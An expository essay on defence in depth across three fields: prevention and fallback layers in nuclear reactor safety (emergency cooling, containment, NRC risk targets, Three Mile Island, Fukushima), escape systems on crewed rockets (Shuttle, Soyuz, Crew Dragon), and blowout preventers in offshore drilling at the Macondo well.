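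In the first relevant tests, in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the injected water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its channels had a different shape, so the tests did not show that real emergency cooling systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations behind those systems.

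The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and rushed out interim rules in June 1971 that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group, called the rules vague and meaningless. After two years of public hearings, the AEC announced new requirements in December 1973. Some engineers were already satisfied, including Leeper (1973), who argued in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?* that computer simulations, checked against a variety of experiments, gave assurance that the systems would respond adequately.

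### The large break and the small leak

Designers sized emergency cooling mainly for the worst leak they could picture, in which the largest pipe in the cooling circuit breaks in two and water pours from both ends. The AEC required protection against a range of breaks, but the NRC acknowledged in *Task II.E.2* that reviewers never examined the analyses of small breaks as closely as those of large ones.

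To power the pumps in time after a large break, diesel generators had to start from cold and reach full speed in about ten seconds. Repeated tests of these fast starts wore out the engines, and in 1984 the NRC encouraged stations to do fewer of them. This was an induced hazard, because a requirement meant for a very rare leak could leave the generators less reliable in an ordinary power cut.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power stations. In such an assessment, analysts list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most of that risk came from small leaks and ordinary disruptions, such as a failure of the normal water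 supply.

Small leaks mattered partly because they were more common. The study's estimates, per reactor per year, were:

| Diameter of the break | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| over 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 |
| half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 |

On these figures, breaks of 6 inches or less are 13 times as frequent as larger ones. Among 70 reactors, roughly the number operating in the United States in the early 1980s, one of these smaller breaks would happen about every 11 years.

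A small leak can also be harder to handle than a large break. After a large break, the pressure falls quickly and the low-pressure pumps can soon deliver a great deal of water, but after a small leak the pressure may stay high, so the core depends on the high-pressure pumps. The study estimated that these pumps fail about once in every 80 times they are needed in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type. The equivalent system in a boiling water reactor was estimated to fail about one time in ten, although operators there can also release the pressure and use the low-pressure pumps. The water level is also harder to predict after a small leak, and there are many more places where one could start.

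### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979 with an ordinary malfunction, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, creating a small leak, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed.

The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow because a misleading water gauge led them to believe the cooling circuit was too full. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and only a little radioactive material escaped.

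The American Nuclear Society later judged that the operators could have stopped the accident if they had had a measurement of the water level in the core and had believed it, and that restarting the pumps probably saved the reactor vessel. The accident gives only limited support to containment as a fallback, because the molten fuel never left the vessel and the floor did not have to withstand the scenario that had worried the Committee in 1966.

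The NRC's follow-up work included an item on reducing "reliance" on emergency cooling. Stations had been using the system for events other than leaks, and the NRC wanted to know whether it was reliable enough for this wider use. The item only required owners to report every period in the previous five years when emergency cooling had been out of service, and to propose improvements if necessary. The NRC expected this to lead to equipment changes, but it did not estimate how much they would reduce the risk.

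The analysts estimated the benefit of a companion item, research on small leaks and unusual upsets, by assuming that better training and instruments would cut certain operator errors by a third. On that assumption, there would be 5.2 fewer core melts per million reactor-years in pressurised water reactors, about a tenth of the total risk in the 1975 study, and 0.18 fewer in boiling water reactors. The tests were more reassuring than those of 1971. By 1985, the NRC's staff had concluded that emergency cooling would be adequate for small leaks even if one piece of equipment failed.

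A third item dealt with errors in the small-leak calculations, and it shows how far such estimates depend on judgement. The analysts multiplied four numbers:

- 0.0013 small leaks a year
- a 10% chance that the reactor would get hotter than calculated
- at most a 10% chance of a serious equipment failure
- at most a 5% chance that significant core damage would follow

The product is about 7 in 10 million a year, and the NRC gave the item a low priority. The NRC said the 10% chance of extra heating was pure judgement, and the last two figures were rough upper limits.

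### Hidden defects in both layers

In August 1997 NRC inspectors found a flaw at the DC Cook station in Michigan that had gone undetected through all this work. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *UCS Causes Meltdowns at US Nuclear Reactors (no, really)* that the safety studies assumed water from a leak would collect where the emergency pumps could draw it up. But some of it first had to fill two other spaces, one of them to a depth of more than 11 feet. Water from a large break would fill these spaces quickly, but after a small or medium break the storage tanks might run dry first, leaving the pumps without enough water to protect the core. The owner shut down both reactors and fixed the problem by boring holes in a wall.

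The fallback at the same station was also in poor condition. Its containment relied on about 2.6 million pounds of ice to condense steam, held in metal baskets with 194,400 screws. An engineer at a similar station had found many broken screws and had warned colleagues elsewhere, including at Cook. Inspectors later found debris, faulty welds and faulty doors in Cook's ice system, and the repairs kept both reactors shut until 2000. The cooling system had a design flaw, while the ice system had problems of both design and upkeep. Staff and regulators had overlooked the problems in both systems for years, and this kind of weak oversight can undermine both prevention and fallback.

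Operators ran the Davis-Besse station in Ohio for two decades with a defect they knew how to fix in its high-pressure emergency pumps, according to *Davis-Besse’s Forgotten Fix* from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The core would have melted only if other pumps had also failed.

### What the official figures imply

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, is guidance for stations that want to change the conditions of their licence. It names four layers: a robust plant, prevention of core damage, containment, and protection of the public through siting, shelter and evacuation. A change must preserve a "reasonable balance" among them. This means that it must not significantly weaken any layer, even if it strengthens others, though the layers need not have equal shares.

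The guide also uses two figures. One is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The other is a frequency of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes quickly, before measures such as evacuation have taken effect. The NRC calls these figures indicative, and it applies them as follows:

| Calculated increase in core damage, per year | Usual treatment |
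|---|---|
| below 1 in a million | the NRC will consider the change |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | the NRC will consider it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| above 1 in 100,000 | the NRC would not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter.

The two figures together imply a standard for the fallback. If a station has core damage once in 10,000 years, it can have a large early release once in 100,000 years only if no more than one core-damage accident in ten leads to such a release. A fallback with a 10% failure rate sounds weak beside the reliability that engineers expect of emergency pumps. And if prevention improves, the standard becomes weaker still:

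| Core damage, once in | Share that may lead to a large early release |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 10 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 5 |
| 50,000 years | 1 in 2 |
| 100,000 years | all |

A station in the last row could meet the figure with no containment. The NRC applies the same reasoning when a reactor is shut down and its containment is open, and suggests that the station then aim for core damage no more than once in 100,000 years, so that prevention makes up for the missing fallback. The requirement not to weaken any layer is essential because an owner with good prevention could otherwise meet the figures while neglecting containment.

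In 1986 two NRC commissioners wanted containment to fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core-damage accidents, but the Commission never adopted this as policy. In 1999 the Advisory Committee noted that if core damage happened once in 10,000 years, a containment failure rate of about 1 in 2 was generally enough to meet the NRC's safety goal for early deaths. That rate can be consistent with the 1-in-10 figure because many containment failures are late or small. The two would match if 1 failure in 5 caused a large early release.

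The NRC uses large early release as a stand-in for the risk of early deaths, so the measure leaves out slow releases and most of the harm from contaminated land.

These figures come from the 2018 edition of the guide. In May 2025 the US president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months, so the figures and the related rules may change.

### Layers by rule or by calculation

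The dispute behind these numbers is whether a station should have a fallback even when calculations suggest it does not need one. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) sets out both positions most fully. It is a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC, with a paper attached.

On the "structuralist" view, designers should keep asking what would happen if a barrier failed, and provide for it. This view requires containment and emergency planning however unlikely a core melt may seem. On the "rationalist" view, regulators should set numerical targets, calculate whether the design meets them, and then add layers only to compensate for what the calculation leaves uncertain. The letter acknowledges that, on this view, a reactor might conceivably meet the target for large early releases without a containment.

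The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote about defence in depth because it thought officials were using it arbitrarily to delay changes that risk calculations supported. Its examples included limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and rules for digital controls. Without a test of when protection is sufficient, someone can always ask for another layer. E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* reports that risk assessment appealed to regulators partly because it offered a way to avoid piling "one safety system on the back of another".

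The Committee proposed limits on core damage, on large early releases, and on the uncertainty in the estimate of those releases. A design that met the first two limits could still exceed the third. Its designers would then have to add protection, such as a better containment, or reduce the estimated releases until the uncertainty mattered less.

Fire is an example of how this would work where the risk calculation is weak. Analysts estimate how often fires occur, what share are large enough to do damage, and what share start where cables for several safety systems run together. Both shares are largely guesses, so the Committee would impose strict inspections where those cables run together. Risk assessments at the time left out smoke, so the Committee might also require barriers against it.

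The third test is hard to apply because it depends on knowing how much the calculation has missed. The Committee suggested setting the limit on measurable uncertainty low enough to allow for the uncertainty that cannot be measured, but someone still has to guess how large that is. The results of 1971 surprised engineers who had believed their models, so a limit on the uncertainty they had measured would not have helped much.

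But the structuralist approach has also had failures. Reviewers neglected small leaks while it was in force. The attached paper adds that the approach also missed another important accident, in which water escapes from the high-pressure circuit into weaker connected pipes. These pipes can run outside the containment, so the water bypasses it. Requiring several layers of protection does not identify the accidents that could defeat them all, and analysts found this one through risk assessment.

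The paper's practical proposal was to require a balance between prevention and mitigation at the top level and let calculation decide the details. It predicted that the rationalist view would eventually prevail, once risk models could handle most of what mattered. Ferrante and colleagues also want to combine the two views, and to include procedures and maintenance in assessments of defence in depth. The accident record suggests that estimates of core damage are much less certain than they look. As long as that is so, requiring a containment and letting calculation decide its details seems the better policy.

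### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan off from the grid. Its diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with electrical panels and batteries. Three reactors lost cooling over the next few days and their cores melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings.

This was the kind of common-cause failure that makes f × q far too optimistic. The station had several ways to cool the core and a way to vent its containments, but nearly all of them depended on electrical power or on equipment that the flood had damaged. Another diesel generator in the same basement would have made little difference.

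The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written after the accident, puts prevention first, largely because of timing. If no water reaches the reactor vessel, core damage begins within one to four hours. In a boiling water reactor without power, operators typically don't have to vent the containment until about 16 to 24 hours have passed. Equipment from a regional emergency centre would probably arrive too late to save the core, though it could help afterwards. The Society therefore recommends waterproof generator rooms, with air intakes above the highest possible flood, and protected batteries, since even steam-driven pumps need batteries for their controls.

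Evacuation, the last fallback, did work. Over three or four days the authorities moved about 185,000 people out of the area within 20 kilometres of the plant, and the American Nuclear Society considers that this protected them adequately. But the evacuation itself was dangerous for hospital patients and elderly people, and some of them died. Because of this hazard, US guidance cited by the Society sometimes recommends sheltering people who are hard to move instead of evacuating them.

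By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and three accidents had severely damaged a core, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, about twice the rate in the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately gives one per 2,900. Three accidents at very different stations are weak evidence about any particular reactor, but they don't support estimates far below the NRC's figure.

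The accident also reopened the American argument about fallbacks. Boiling water reactors like those at Fukushima have small containments, and operators may have to vent steam to keep them from bursting. A filter on the vent would trap much of the radioactive material. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filters for about 30 reactors. They conceded that the quantifiable benefits did not exceed the costs, and based their recommendation on the importance of containment to defence in depth. In 2013 the commissioners ordered vents that could work during a severe accident, but not filters. In 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required further protection.

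Suppose, as an illustration, that a filter costs $20 million, the reactor has 25 years left to run, and core damage happens once in 50,000 years. There is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the filter will be needed, so it must avert $40 billion of harm in an accident to be worth its cost. If core damage happens once in 5,000 years, close to the historical rate, the filter needs to avert only $4 billion. The case for the filter therefore depends mostly on how far one trusts the estimate of f, which is also where structuralists and rationalists disagree.

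### Reactors without a core to melt

Some new reactor designs do not fit this scheme. Certain molten-salt reactors, for example, use fuel that is liquid in normal operation, so "core melt" cannot be the central event. An industry team led by the utility Southern Company, under contract to the US Department of Energy, has therefore redefined prevention and mitigation. SciPod, a website that summarises research, describes the new definitions.

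One approach considers the whole sequence of events instead of drawing a single line between prevention and mitigation. A system prevents if it stops a disturbance from becoming something worse, and mitigates if it limits the damage after an earlier failure. The same system can do both. Its reliability (how often it works) counts towards prevention, and its capability (how much it can cope with when it works) counts towards mitigation. Designers set targets for each, and generally rely more on mitigation for frequent events and more on prevention for rare, severe ones.

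This solves the problem that led officials to assign emergency cooling to one line of defence in 1967 and another in 1971. It also makes the balance harder for outsiders to check. An inspector can see whether a station has a containment building, but needs a full risk assessment to judge whether hundreds of accident sequences together have enough mitigation. That assessment will be least reliable for a new type of reactor, because there is little operating experience to draw on.

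## Escape systems on crewed rockets

Rocket engineers, like the designers of new reactors, have little operating experience because each type of crewed rocket flies so rarely. The main hazard is the large load of propellant burning close to the crew. If the central event is the loss of the rocket on the way to orbit, reliable engines are prevention, and an escape system that carries the crew clear of a failing rocket is a fallback. Most crewed capsules have had such a system. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011, but after the first four flights the crew had no way to escape during launch.

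### Two minutes without a way out

The Shuttle's crew sat in the orbiter, a winged spaceplane attached to the side of a large fuel tank. Three main engines on the orbiter and two solid rocket boosters beside the tank lifted the Shuttle off the ground. The boosters burned for about two minutes, and nobody could shut them down.

NASA had planned carefully for the loss of one of the shuttle's main engines. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the crew could then turn back to Florida, glide to Africa or Europe, circle the Earth once and land, or continue to a lower orbit. If two engines failed in the first five or six minutes, the orbiter would come down in the sea. NASA's panels thought the crew would probably not survive the impact.

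Shuttle crews had no way to escape a failing booster. The vehicle could not detect that a booster was about to fail, and separating the orbiter from the tank normally took 18 seconds. NASA added a three-second version to the flight software, but analysis showed that if the orbiter separated while the boosters were still firing, it would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently, probably killing the crew.

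### What NASA considered and rejected

In 1971 Rockwell International, which later built the orbiter, compared three escape systems. The Commission's report gives the results, with costs in 1971 dollars:

| System | Altitude limit | Speed, feet per second | Added weight | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ejection seats | 60,000 feet | up to 2,000 | 1,760 pounds | $10 million |
| Enclosed ejection seats | 100,000 feet | up to 3,000 | 5,200 pounds | $7 million |
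| Separable crew cabin | 100,000 feet | 8,000 or more | 14,000 pounds | $292 million |

Only the separable cabin could save more than two people. It would have cost less than 6% of the $5.15 billion that NASA had promised to develop the whole Shuttle for. The weight was a bigger obstacle, since 14,000 pounds is more than a fifth of the 65,000 pounds of cargo the Shuttle was meant to carry. By 1986 the estimated weight of adding such a cabin to the existing orbiters had reached 30,000 pounds, and nobody had worked out the cost.

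NASA fitted ejection seats for the first four Space Shuttle flights, which had crews of two. The seats offered good protection during the descent, but pilots who ejected during launch would have passed through the rocket exhaust. The flight deck had no room for more than two ejection seats, so NASA stopped using them when larger crews began to fly.

Even a separable cabin would probably have been practical only if the boosters' thrust could be stopped first. Early design reviews found that a sudden loss of thrust would strain the orbiter so much that it would need an extra 19,600 pounds of reinforcement. NASA dropped the idea of stopping the thrust in April 1973, partly because it judged that proper design would prevent booster failures. When a senior official raised the idea again in 1982, Gerald Griffin, director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, advised against further study. He considered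 most of the relevant failures very unlikely and warned that the venting gas and shock might be "as great a hazard as the problem to be corrected".

Griffin's point about induced hazards was reasonable, and NASA had other good grounds for doubting each of these systems. But much of the difficulty came from the early decision to put the crew beside the fuel tank instead of on top of the rocket. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* quotes a 1969 NASA task group that wanted crews to be as safe as passengers on commercial jets. Airliners have no ejection seats because they hardly ever need them, so NASA could safely leave them out only if the Shuttle was about as reliable as an airliner.

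### A thousandfold disagreement

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

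The record of solid rockets did not support the managers' estimate. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 4%. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. If each of the Shuttle's two boosters had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, a booster would fail on about 1 flight in 50, and the chance of at least one such failure in the first 25 flights would be about 40%. By the managers' estimate, the chance of losing a Shuttle for any reason in those flights was 0.025%.

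Managers took earlier safe flights as evidence that the risk was small. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman argued that erosion of any depth meant the design had failed. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster leaked, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

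Later estimates of the risk were closer to the engineers' figure or exceeded it. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a study for NASA immediately after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78 per flight. It gives NASA's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000, higher than the figure Feynman heard from managers but still far too low. NASA recalculated the risk after 30 years of flights. According to a press report copied on the space history site collectSPACE, the chance of disaster had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. On those figures, NASA had only about a 7% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*, so either it was very lucky or the new estimates are somewhat too high.

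Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the same kind of analysis and found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. NASA had removed the ejection seats after four flights, believing that test flights would settle the unknowns, but if the retrospective figures are roughly right, the fifth flight was no safer than the first.

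### Whether an escape system would have saved the two crews

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that any escape system it reviewed, or any combination of them, would have saved *Challenger*'s crew. The failure developed very quickly, and the crew had no warning. Robert Crippen, an astronaut who flew on the first Shuttle mission, said he knew of no escape system that would have worked.

A NASA medical inquiry published a few weeks later found that the forces of the break-up were probably too small to kill the crew. Their cabin came away largely intact and hit the sea more than two and a half minutes later. A cabin built to separate and carry its own parachutes might therefore have given the crew some chance, if the parachutes had survived the break-up. Ejection seats or a bail-out hatch would almost certainly not have helped.

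NASA later gave crews parachutes and a pole that guided them clear of the wing as they jumped from a hatch. The Commission had asked for such an escape method for use in controlled, gliding flight. Managers told the Los Angeles Times that improvements since 1986 had given astronauts a chance of surviving an explosion like *Challenger*'s. That seems optimistic, since the crew could use the pole only if the orbiter was intact and flying steadily.

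A piece of foam from the fuel tank made a hole in *Columbia*'s left wing during launch, and hot gas entered the wing on re-entry in February 2003. The orbiter broke up while moving at roughly 18,000 feet per second, at an altitude of about 200,000 feet, twice the limit of even the separable cabin in Rockwell's table. All seven of its crew died. A launch escape system would not have helped either, because the launch seemed normal and the crew would have had no reason to use it.

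The *Columbia* accident investigators concluded that if NASA had discovered the heat shield damage early in the flight, it might have been able to launch the Shuttle *Atlantis* in time to rescue the crew. They called this fallback challenging but feasible. After the accident, NASA had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit, and it prepared plans for rescue flights.

### Capsules and the crew-loss formula

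A capsule on top of a rocket is easier to save. Usually, a solid-fuel motor on a tower above the capsule pulls the crew clear within seconds so that parachutes can lower them to the ground. NASA returned to this layout in 2005, when it studied replacements for the Shuttle. The study's *Ground Rules and Assumptions* called for an abort option in every phase of a mission, as far as possible.

The preferred design used a single Shuttle booster as its first stage. Its escape tower weighed 9,300 pounds, according to NASA's *Launch Vehicles and Earth Departure Stages*, and the rocket would drop it about three minutes after launch. A separable cabin on the Shuttle would have reduced cargo capacity much more, because the Shuttle would have had to carry the cabin's extra weight all the way to orbit.

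The 2005 study calculated the risk to the crew with a version of f × q, counted per launch instead of per year:

chance of losing the crew in ascent = chance of losing the rocket × chance that the abort fails.

For the preferred rocket, NASA's *Risk and Reliability* gives 0.22% × 23% = 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000. For each rocket it considered, NASA published the chance of losing the mission and the chance of losing the crew. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of aborts that NASA expected to fail:

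| Rocket option | Mission lost, 1 in | Crew lost, 1 in | Aborts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle booster, one Shuttle main engine above | 460 | 2,021 | 23% |
| Longer Shuttle booster, four new small engines above | 182 | 1,429 | 13% |
| Delta IV with new upper stage | 172 | 1,100 | 16% |
| Atlas V with new upper stage | 149 | 957 | 16% |
| Atlas Evolved | 79 | 614 | 13% |

Without an escape system, every loss of the rocket would probably kill the crew, so the preferred rocket would lose its crew once in 460 launches instead of once in 2,021. The Atlas V was about three times as likely to fail as the preferred rocket, but with an escape system it would still have been twice as safe for the crew as the preferred rocket without one.

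The preferred rocket was the most reliable in the table, but it also had the highest share of failed aborts. In NASA's model, crew survival depended on whether a failure came with enough warning for the escape system to act. Engineers may find slower failures easier to prevent. If so, a more reliable rocket's remaining failures would be mostly sudden ones that leave too little time to abort.

Even 23% may have been optimistic. *Why Solid Rocket Motors Can Be Very Dangerous* (Cowing, 2013) quotes a study based on the destruction of a Titan IV, a rocket with comparable solid boosters. According to the study, debris from the booster would destroy the capsule in any abort between about 30 and 60 seconds into the flight, which is about a fifth of the first stage's flight. The destruction of the booster would then be a common cause of losing both the rocket and the capsule.

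The figures in the table also describe rockets with some flight experience. NASA used a model to estimate a 19% chance of losing the mission and a 1.9% chance of losing the crew on the new spacecraft's first crewed flight to the space station. Four years later, the combined chance of losing a crew across two flights had fallen to about 0.1%. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found that new rockets have failed much more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually model a mature rocket. An escape system is therefore most valuable on early flights.

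### Successful aborts, and accidents caused by the abort system

Escape systems have saved crews on the Soyuz, the rocket and capsule that the Soviet Union and later Russia have used since the 1960s. In September 1983, a fire broke out under a Soyuz shortly before launch. *Surviving a bad day* (Jones, 2014) describes how the escape system lifted the two cosmonauts off the burning rocket. The fire had burned through the control cables, so controllers had to send the escape command by radio, and the rocket exploded seconds after the crew escaped.

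In October 2018, about two minutes after launch, one of the side boosters on another Soyuz failed to separate cleanly and struck the core of the rocket. The escape tower had already dropped away on schedule, but smaller motors on the capsule's cover pulled the capsule clear. The Russian cosmonaut Aleksey Ovchinin and the American astronaut Nick Hague landed safely.

Escape systems have also caused accidents. In December 1966, Soviet controllers called off the launch of an uncrewed Soyuz after its engines had started firing. About half an hour later, when workers had returned to the pad, the escape system went off. The rocket's gyroscopes were still running, and the Earth's rotation had changed their readings as if the rocket had tilted. The escape motor set the rocket on fire, and it exploded, killing at least one person.

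SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule has abort engines in its sides instead of in a tower, so it carries them and their propellant for the whole flight. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon exploded on the ground just before a test of those engines. Propellant had leaked past a valve into a helium line, and when the system was pressurized, the liquid hit a titanium valve and started a fire. Nobody was hurt, but the same capsule had been docked to the International Space Station a month earlier. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until pressure bursts them.

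These accidents don't outweigh the benefit of an escape system at the failure rates in the 2005 study. On the preferred rocket, the system would save a crew about once in 600 launches, so it would have to kill a crew about that often to cancel the benefit. If the rocket failed only once in 100,000 launches, as the Shuttle's managers believed theirs did, the same system would save a crew about once in 130,000 launches, and leaving it out might be sensible.

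The 2005 study *Difficulties with Replacing Crew Launch Abort Systems with Designed Reliability* disputes the view, now held by some engineers, that reusable rockets will become as reliable as airliners and won't need an abort system. It compares the record of past rockets with the safety standards of commercial aviation, putting the success rate of the Soyuz rocket at about 97% over more than 1,000 launches and the Shuttle's at 99%. A reusable rocket might do much better, but its builders would need many thousands of flights to prove a failure rate close to an airliner's.

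### The 1-in-270 limit

NASA now pays private companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* reports two limits on the crews' risk of death: 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry combined, and 1 in 270 for a whole 210-day flight.

The overall risk allowance is 0.37% (1 in 270), of which 0.20% (1 in 500) is for launch and re-entry. That leaves 0.17%, or about 1 in 590, for the months in orbit. If launch takes up half of the allowance for launch and re-entry, a perfect escape system would improve the overall figure only from 1 in 270 to 1 in 370.

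The largest single hazard in NASA's estimates is a strike by a small meteoroid or a piece of orbital debris. A strike may damage the heat shield without the crew noticing, and the spacecraft may then fail on re-entry. A launch abort system does not protect against this. The main prevention is shielding, and the fallbacks are to inspect the spacecraft before it returns and to send another if necessary. After a Soyuz docked at the station lost its coolant in December 2022, probably because of a meteoroid strike, Russia sent up an empty Soyuz to bring the crew home.

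NASA's safety oversight panel once expected neither SpaceX nor Boeing to meet the limits, according to Aviation Week. Before Crew Dragon's first crewed flight in 2020, NASA estimated its risk at 1 in 276. The difference between that figure and the limit of 1 in 270 is much smaller than the likely error in such an estimate, especially for a new spacecraft.

### Fallbacks on the way to the Moon

On a lunar mission, launch accounts for even less of the danger. These are some of the phases in NASA's 2005 estimate:

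| Phase | Mission lost | Losses that kill the crew | Crew lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the crew | 0.22% | 23% | 0.05% |
| Journey out, with the lander attached | 1.00% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Stay on the surface | 0.47% | 82% | 0.39% |
| Docking after take-off from the Moon | 0.26% | 100% | 0.26% |
| Engine burn to leave lunar orbit | 0.25% | 100% | 0.25% |
| Journey home, capsule alone | 0.58% | 53% | 0.31% |

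The chance of losing the crew across all phases is nearly 1.6%, or about 1 in 64, and the launch accounts for only 3% of that risk. The study presents these figures as reasonable estimates for comparing designs, not as exact predictions, and excludes the risk of spacewalks.

The value of a fallback is clearest when the journeys out and home are compared. On the way out, the crew could shelter in the lander if the capsule failed, as the Apollo 13 astronauts did in 1970, so only 8% of failures would kill them. The share rises to 53% on the way home, when they would no longer have the lander.

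The crew had no independent backup for take-off from the Moon, the docking that followed, the burn to leave lunar orbit or re-entry at Earth. Together these phases made up almost two-fifths of the risk to the crew. Prevention was the only protection, so NASA wanted the engines for leaving the Moon to be as simple as possible and planned to gain experience with them first on flights to the space station.

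## Blowout preventers in offshore drilling

If prevention fails, a crew drilling for oil at sea has a fallback that astronauts leaving the Moon would lack. This is the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves and cutting blades on top of the well at the seabed. Before 2010, the oil industry and its American regulator trusted this device more than its record in emergencies justified.

The primary hazard is the pressure of the oil and gas in the rock. If they enter the well faster than the crew can hold them back, they can rush up to the rig and explode. Drillers call an unwanted flow into the well a kick, and a flow they can no longer control a blowout. If the kick is the central event, whatever keeps oil and gas out of the well is prevention and the blowout preventer is a fallback. The device's name instead treats the blowout as the central event, which makes the device a form of prevention.

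### How a crew holds back the oil

The main preventive barrier is drilling mud, a heavy fluid that fills the well and presses down on the oil and gas at the bottom. In the American oil industry's units,

pressure = 0.052 × density × depth,

with pressure in pounds per square inch (psi), density in pounds per gallon and depth in feet. In April 2010 the rig *Deepwater Horizon* was working for BP on the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana. The oil lay roughly 18,000 feet below the rig, at a pressure of about 11,900 psi. Mud weighing 14 pounds per gallon pressed down with 0.052 × 14 × 18,000 = 13,100 psi, which was enough to keep the oil out.

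Cement is the other barrier. Before leaving a finished well, the crew seals the bottom with cement and checks the seal with a negative pressure test. They replace some of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, and see whether pressure builds up or fluid flows out. If either happens, the cement is probably leaking.

The blowout preventer is normally open so that the drill pipe can pass through it. For an ordinary kick, the crew closes rubber rings or rams that seal the space around the pipe. In an emergency, the two blades of the blind shear ram should cut the pipe and seal the whole well. An automatic system called the deadman should trigger these blades if the rig loses its connections to the preventer.

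### The accident of 20 April 2010

On 20 April the crew was plugging the Macondo well so that BP could return later to produce oil from it. The contractor Halliburton had just pumped in cement mixed with nitrogen to make a light foam. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, investigators for the National Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that Halliburton may have used foam that available tests indicated would be unstable. They also found that the volume of cement was low and that BP did not run the instrument survey that might have revealed a poor seal.

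The negative pressure test should have exposed the leak. Pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, but a second pipe, the kill line, showed no flow, and the crew concluded that the cement was sound. A thick fluid used to separate the mud from the seawater may have blocked the kill line.

The crew had little guidance on the test. BP's final written plan of 16 April did not mention it, and instructions for it arrived through a contractor on the afternoon of the 20th. Neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had an internal procedure for interpreting the result. ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* reports that federal rules did not cover the test either. An interim report by the National Academies traced the accident to the decision to continue despite the results of several repeated tests.

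The crew then began replacing the mud in roughly the top 8,400 feet with seawater, which weighs about 8.6 pounds per gallon. The finished column would press down with only

0.052 × (8.6 × 8,400 + 14 × 9,600) = 10,700 psi,

more than 1,000 psi below the pressure of the oil. That is acceptable in a well with sound cement. At Macondo the cement had failed, so the preventer was the only physical barrier left, and it was open.

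The most detailed account of what followed is *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates industrial accidents. Oil and gas flowed into the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed. By then some had passed the open preventer and entered the riser, the long pipe between the seabed and the rig. The gas expanded as it rose, and within two or three minutes it had thrown the riser's contents onto the rig floor.

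The crew closed the preventer, but this could not stop the oil and gas that were already above it. They also sent the flow to a separator, which was meant for small amounts of gas and failed almost at once. The gas then exploded. Eleven people died, 17 suffered serious injuries and 115 escaped from the rig, which later sank. About 4 million barrels of oil and gas leaked.

### Why the blades did not seal the well

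The explosion probably triggered the deadman, which had two control units, either of which could close the blind shear ram. In the first, a wiring fault had drained a battery and disabled the unit. The second had a valve with two electrical coils, miswired so that they worked against each other. If both had received power, the valve would have stayed shut. The unit apparently worked only because one of its batteries had also run down, which left one coil to open the valve alone.

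The blades then closed on a drill pipe that had buckled and lay off-centre, so they could not close fully. The Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas (DNV) had already identified the trapped pipe as the main cause in the first forensic examination (Claims Journal, 2011).

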